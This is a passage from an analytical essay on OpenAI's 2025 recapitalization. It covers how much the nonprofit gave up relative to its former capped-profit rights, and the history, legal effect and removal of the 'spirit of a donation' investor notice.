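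Brockman's reply doesn't answer the objection, because a charity can be very rich and still have sold something for less than it was worth. Musk's claim is also too simple, because the nonprofit never had a right to the first C dollars and so can't have lost them. It gave up the difference between the old and new terms, which is 0.74T − C, where T is the total OpenAI pays out. If C is $100 billion, the nonprofit loses $640 billion on payouts of $1 trillion and $3.6 trillion on payouts of $5 trillion. If C and total payouts are both $1 trillion, it gains $260 billion.

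OpenAI can fairly say that the money arrives sooner and is more certain. In its October 2025 announcement, it said that the nonprofit "now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". But the Foundation gave only about $41 million in grants in 2025, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that much of its wealth exists on paper. This criticism is weak because the Foundation had held its shares for only two months of that year, but it will get stronger if grants stay small.

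OpenAI also argues that it could not have raised enough capital with the caps in place, so total payouts would have been smaller. This is its best argument, but the increase in payouts would have to be large. If the old structure would have paid out $1 trillion in total, with investors limited to $100 billion, the new one has to pay out about $3.5 trillion in total for the nonprofit to receive the same amount. The required increase is smaller if the limit on investors' payouts would have kept growing.

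The critics have the better case for the outcomes that matter most. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would make orders of magnitude more than it owed its investors. If T were 100 times C, the nonprofit would have received 99% of the payouts on the old terms, against at most 26% on the new terms, before counting the warrant. Investors who buy shares today at a valuation of $1.25 trillion are also betting on payouts larger than that valuation implies, and even the higher estimate of C puts the break-even point at only $1.35 trillion.

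The board approved the exchange unanimously and took advice from independent financial advisers. OpenAI doesn't say on the structure page how much those advisers thought the nonprofit's old rights were worth, or how much they assumed the capped claims added up to.

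## What became of the warning that investing is like making a donation?

The profit cap limited how much an investor could receive. OpenAI also warned investors that they might get nothing back and that the company had no duty to make a profit. It put this warning at the front of its contracts and later added it to the structure page, where it advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

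### The purple box

The notice seems to be older than OpenAI LP. While OpenAI was drafting terms for its for-profit business, Altman wrote in an email that investors "should never expect a profit, see purple box below". Shivon Zilis, who was a director of the nonprofit by 2019, forwarded the email to Musk, and it came up at the 2026 trial, according to Lopatto's (2026) live blog for The Verge. The email was probably written between February 2018, when Musk left the board, and March 2019. Musk's financial manager, Jared Birchall, responded to the term sheet by asking whether Altman would offer Musk a board seat, which suggests that Musk no longer had one.

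OpenAI showed the box as a picture in its March 2019 announcement, so plain-text copies lack its wording. The box presumably used the terms "general partner" and "limited partners", because the caption explains both. Not For Private Gain's letter of May 2025 says the announcement reproduced contract passages that put the mission ahead of profit.

The announcement doesn't show whether the donation line was already in the box. The earliest firm evidence of the line is from November 2023, when readers quoted it online during the crisis over Altman's dismissal. The version they quoted names OpenAI Global, LLC, the operating company in which Microsoft invested.

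One related contract that is public has a shorter notice. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April, governed a company through which employees apparently held their stakes. Their units vested over four years, and OpenAI could make members withdraw after they stopped working there. The notice is on the cover, under the heading "Important". Its paragraph about the mission is almost identical to the one readers quoted that November, but it omits the lines about risk, donations and the future of money.

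So OpenAI did sometimes use the mission paragraph by itself, and the 2019 box may have been the short version too. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* also attributes the donation line to the operating company's agreement, and doesn't mention it when describing the partnership's agreement. But neither point is strong evidence. Employees mostly received their stakes for their work, so advising them to think of the stake as a donation would have made little sense in their contract, whatever was in the investors' contracts.

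The donation line also fits OpenAI's situation in 2019 better than its situation in 2023. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was working only on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Investors who expect to be paid after AGI have good reason to wonder what money will be worth by then. One of the first investors was Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, which would have been familiar with "the spirit of a donation". The line could easily date from 2019. Readers can check the picture in the original post to be sure.

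### What the notice changed

The version for OpenAI Global has three lines set off by asterisks, followed by the mission paragraph. Some of its clauses only warn investors, while others change what the company owes them.

| Clause | Type | Effect on investors' rights |
|---|---|---|
| "a high-risk investment", in which investors could lose their contribution | Warning | None |
| View the investment "in the spirit of a donation" | Advice | None |
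| "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world" | Warning | None |
| The mission and Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" | Contract term | Management must put the mission first |
| The company "may never make a profit" | Warning | None |
| It is "under no obligation to do so" | Contract term | Investors can't insist that it seek a profit |
| It may reinvest any or all of its cash flow "without any obligation to the Members" | Contract term | Investors can't insist on being paid |

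The donation line is the best known, but it had no legal effect. Unlike a donor, who gives the money up, an investor in OpenAI Global kept a contractual right to a share of any profits the company paid out, up to the cap, even if they ignored the advice.

In 2019, OpenAI gave an example of how the clause about the mission could leave investors with nothing. To avoid a race that would make it hard to prioritise safety, it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors then got "reduced or zero payouts". Directors of an ordinary corporation who did this would risk a shareholder lawsuit, but OpenAI's investors had agreed in advance that the mission came first.

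The reinvestment clause is less unusual than it looks, because directors of ordinary corporations also decide whether to pay dividends, and many fast-growing companies pay none for years. But those directors are supposed to reinvest to make shareholders richer eventually. OpenAI put its mission first, so it could spend all its cash on research that would never earn anything. The Aestas cover extends this freedom to the cash of both Aestas and OpenAI Global, so employees had accepted that the money might never leave either company.

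Both 2023 notices end by referring readers to Section 6.4 of the agreement for details. That section isn't in the published part of the Aestas agreement, and OpenAI Global's own agreement was not public when Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general in May 2025. So the notices summarize a rule that outsiders haven't seen and that may have exceptions. The exhibits from Musk v. Altman are probably the best place to look for the full text, since the trial dealt with the term sheet and the emails about it.

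Some terms in the published part of the Aestas agreement mattered more to employees than the future of money. Members could not sell their units without the company's consent. When OpenAI organised a sale, the manager decided who could take part, how many units they could sell, and at what price. A member who withdrew would lose every unit unless they signed a general release of legal claims against the company within 60 days.

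Employees may not have signed this version themselves. Altman signed it for the manager, OpenAI GP LLC, and again for the existing members, for whom OpenAI GP LLC held a power of attorney. Members had presumably granted that power in an earlier contract. Still, this differs from the 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that all investors and employees sign agreements accepting that the Charter comes first.

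### Why a contract could do this

OpenAI could rank investors below the mission because its for-profit entities were a partnership and LLCs. Delaware law gives such businesses wide freedom to set managers' duties to the owners by contract, more than it gives corporations. The contract can expand, narrow or remove most of the usual duties, but every party must still honour it in good faith.

OpenAI advertised its use of this freedom on its 2023 structure page, which said that the operating agreement encoded the "primacy of the mission above all" and that every investor and employee was subject to the agreement. According to Not For Private Gain, the company had changed its duties by contract to match the nonprofit's. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* likewise describes the clause as legally binding on the company's management.

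Investors were unlikely to enforce a duty that put them second. But the nonprofit managed the company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had no money at stake, could act if the nonprofit's directors neglected its charitable purpose.

OpenAI also had a tax reason for the clause. A charity that goes into business with private investors can lose its tax exemption if the business puts the investors' profits ahead of the charity's purpose. In its tax return for 2021, OpenAI said it had no written policy on joint ventures with the partnership but "took extensive steps to safeguard its exempt status". The steps included requiring a partnership agreement that put the charity's purposes ahead of maximising the other participants' profits, and requiring that the partnership's contracts with the nonprofit be on market terms or terms that favoured the nonprofit.

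The mission clause is weaker evidence of idealism than it first appears, because OpenAI needed something like it to protect its tax status. It didn't need the donation line for that, since a charity can protect its exemption without telling investors that money may not matter after AGI. A company trying to raise billions of dollars also has an obvious reason to leave that warning out, so whoever wrote it probably meant it.

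### Sincere promise, fine print or curiosity?

In a message that Lopatto quotes from the trial, Birchall called the original terms a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He thought they made it hard to argue that investors weren't "very focused on ROI" (return on investment). Musk testified that he took Altman's remark about never expecting a profit at face value ("I assumed he meant what he said") but "did not read the fine print". Birchall's message is the better evidence of how a professional saw the deal, because he wrote it privately at the time, while Musk was testifying in a lawsuit where having believed Altman helped his case.

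Some readers took the notice as a serious commitment when it circulated in November 2023. One commenter argued that if investors turned out to have influence over OpenAI's leadership, the structure had failed. This was a reasonable reading of the contract, because investors had accepted that the mission outranked their money and had little legal basis for objecting if the directors sacrificed that money for the mission. But the notice could not stop employees from threatening to leave for Microsoft, which helped bring Altman back.

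In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz were more cautious. They thought OpenAI had designed the structure so that its charitable purposes would drive the whole enterprise, but warned that even the most careful structure would be "for naught" unless the directors did their duty. The directors could still fail to put the mission first, even if the notice left them free to do so.

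Later press coverage treated the notice as an oddity. The heise online article *Investments are donations* says it appeared on OpenAI's website "in black and pink" and contrasts it with OpenAI's wish to become a profit-oriented company. The headline goes further than the notice, which only advised investors to think of their money in the spirit of a donation.

In 2025 the warning made news again. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* called it "chilling" and reported that OpenAI had warned investors that AGI might make money obsolete, though OpenAI had said only that money's role would be hard to know. Presumably few of those buying into OpenAI at the time thought they were making a donation. The same article reported that SoftBank was leading a funding round that valued the company at $300 billion, while current and former employees were selling $6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500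 billion.

By then the donation line worked as ordinary risk disclosure, whatever its writer had intended. On the Aestas cover, even the mission paragraph is next to standard securities warnings, such as a statement that no regulator has approved the agreement. But the mission paragraph changed the company's duties, so the notice was not all boilerplate. NDTV quoted the risk of losing money and the line about money after AGI but left out the mission paragraph. Investors probably gave it more attention. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* suggests that the planned change in directors' duties mattered to investors who had demanded the right to take back tens of billions of dollars.

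### When the warning disappeared

The notice was probably still on the structure page in late summer 2025. NDTV wrote about it in the present tense in an article that appears to date from then, since it mentions a UN report from June and the employee share sale at $500 billion. NDTV relied on Business Insider for some of its facts, so it may not have checked OpenAI's website. The text OpenAI posted on or soon after 28 October has no such notice.

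That leaves a gap of two or three months. The rewrite is by far the most likely time for the removal, because the notice concerned an investment in OpenAI Global, LLC, and the recapitalization gave investors shares in OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI could have removed the notice a few weeks earlier without anyone reporting it, as happened when it changed Microsoft's label in 2023. Captures of the page from September and October 2025 would show whether it did.

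OpenAI had to remove the part of the notice that told investors the mission always outranked profit, because in most decisions it no longer did. The risk warning was still true, since ordinary shares can also become worthless and shareholders bear losses in proportion to their holdings. Yet on the current page OpenAI mentions only gains, writing that the stock "participates proportionally and grows in value with OpenAI Group's success".

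The page doesn't show whether OpenAI still gives investors a similar warning in private. The notice began in contracts and appeared on the website only later, so OpenAI could have deleted the public copy and kept a version in its shareholder agreements. In a separate notice about unauthorised sales of its equity, OpenAI refers to "other terms and conditions applicable to an investment in OpenAI". It also warns that a sale that breaks its transfer rules may leave the buyer with something of "no economic value", but that warning is about invalid sales, not donations or the mission.

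A stock market listing would probably bring some of the old warning back into public view, because a company that sells shares to the American public must normally describe the main risks in a prospectus. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, wants the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses how its governance could cost investors money. The coalition made this argument in an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), which also criticised the SEC's proposal to require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.

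OpenAI would have little reason to tell those investors to think of their shares as a donation, but good reason to tell them that the directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' profits when deciding on safety and security.
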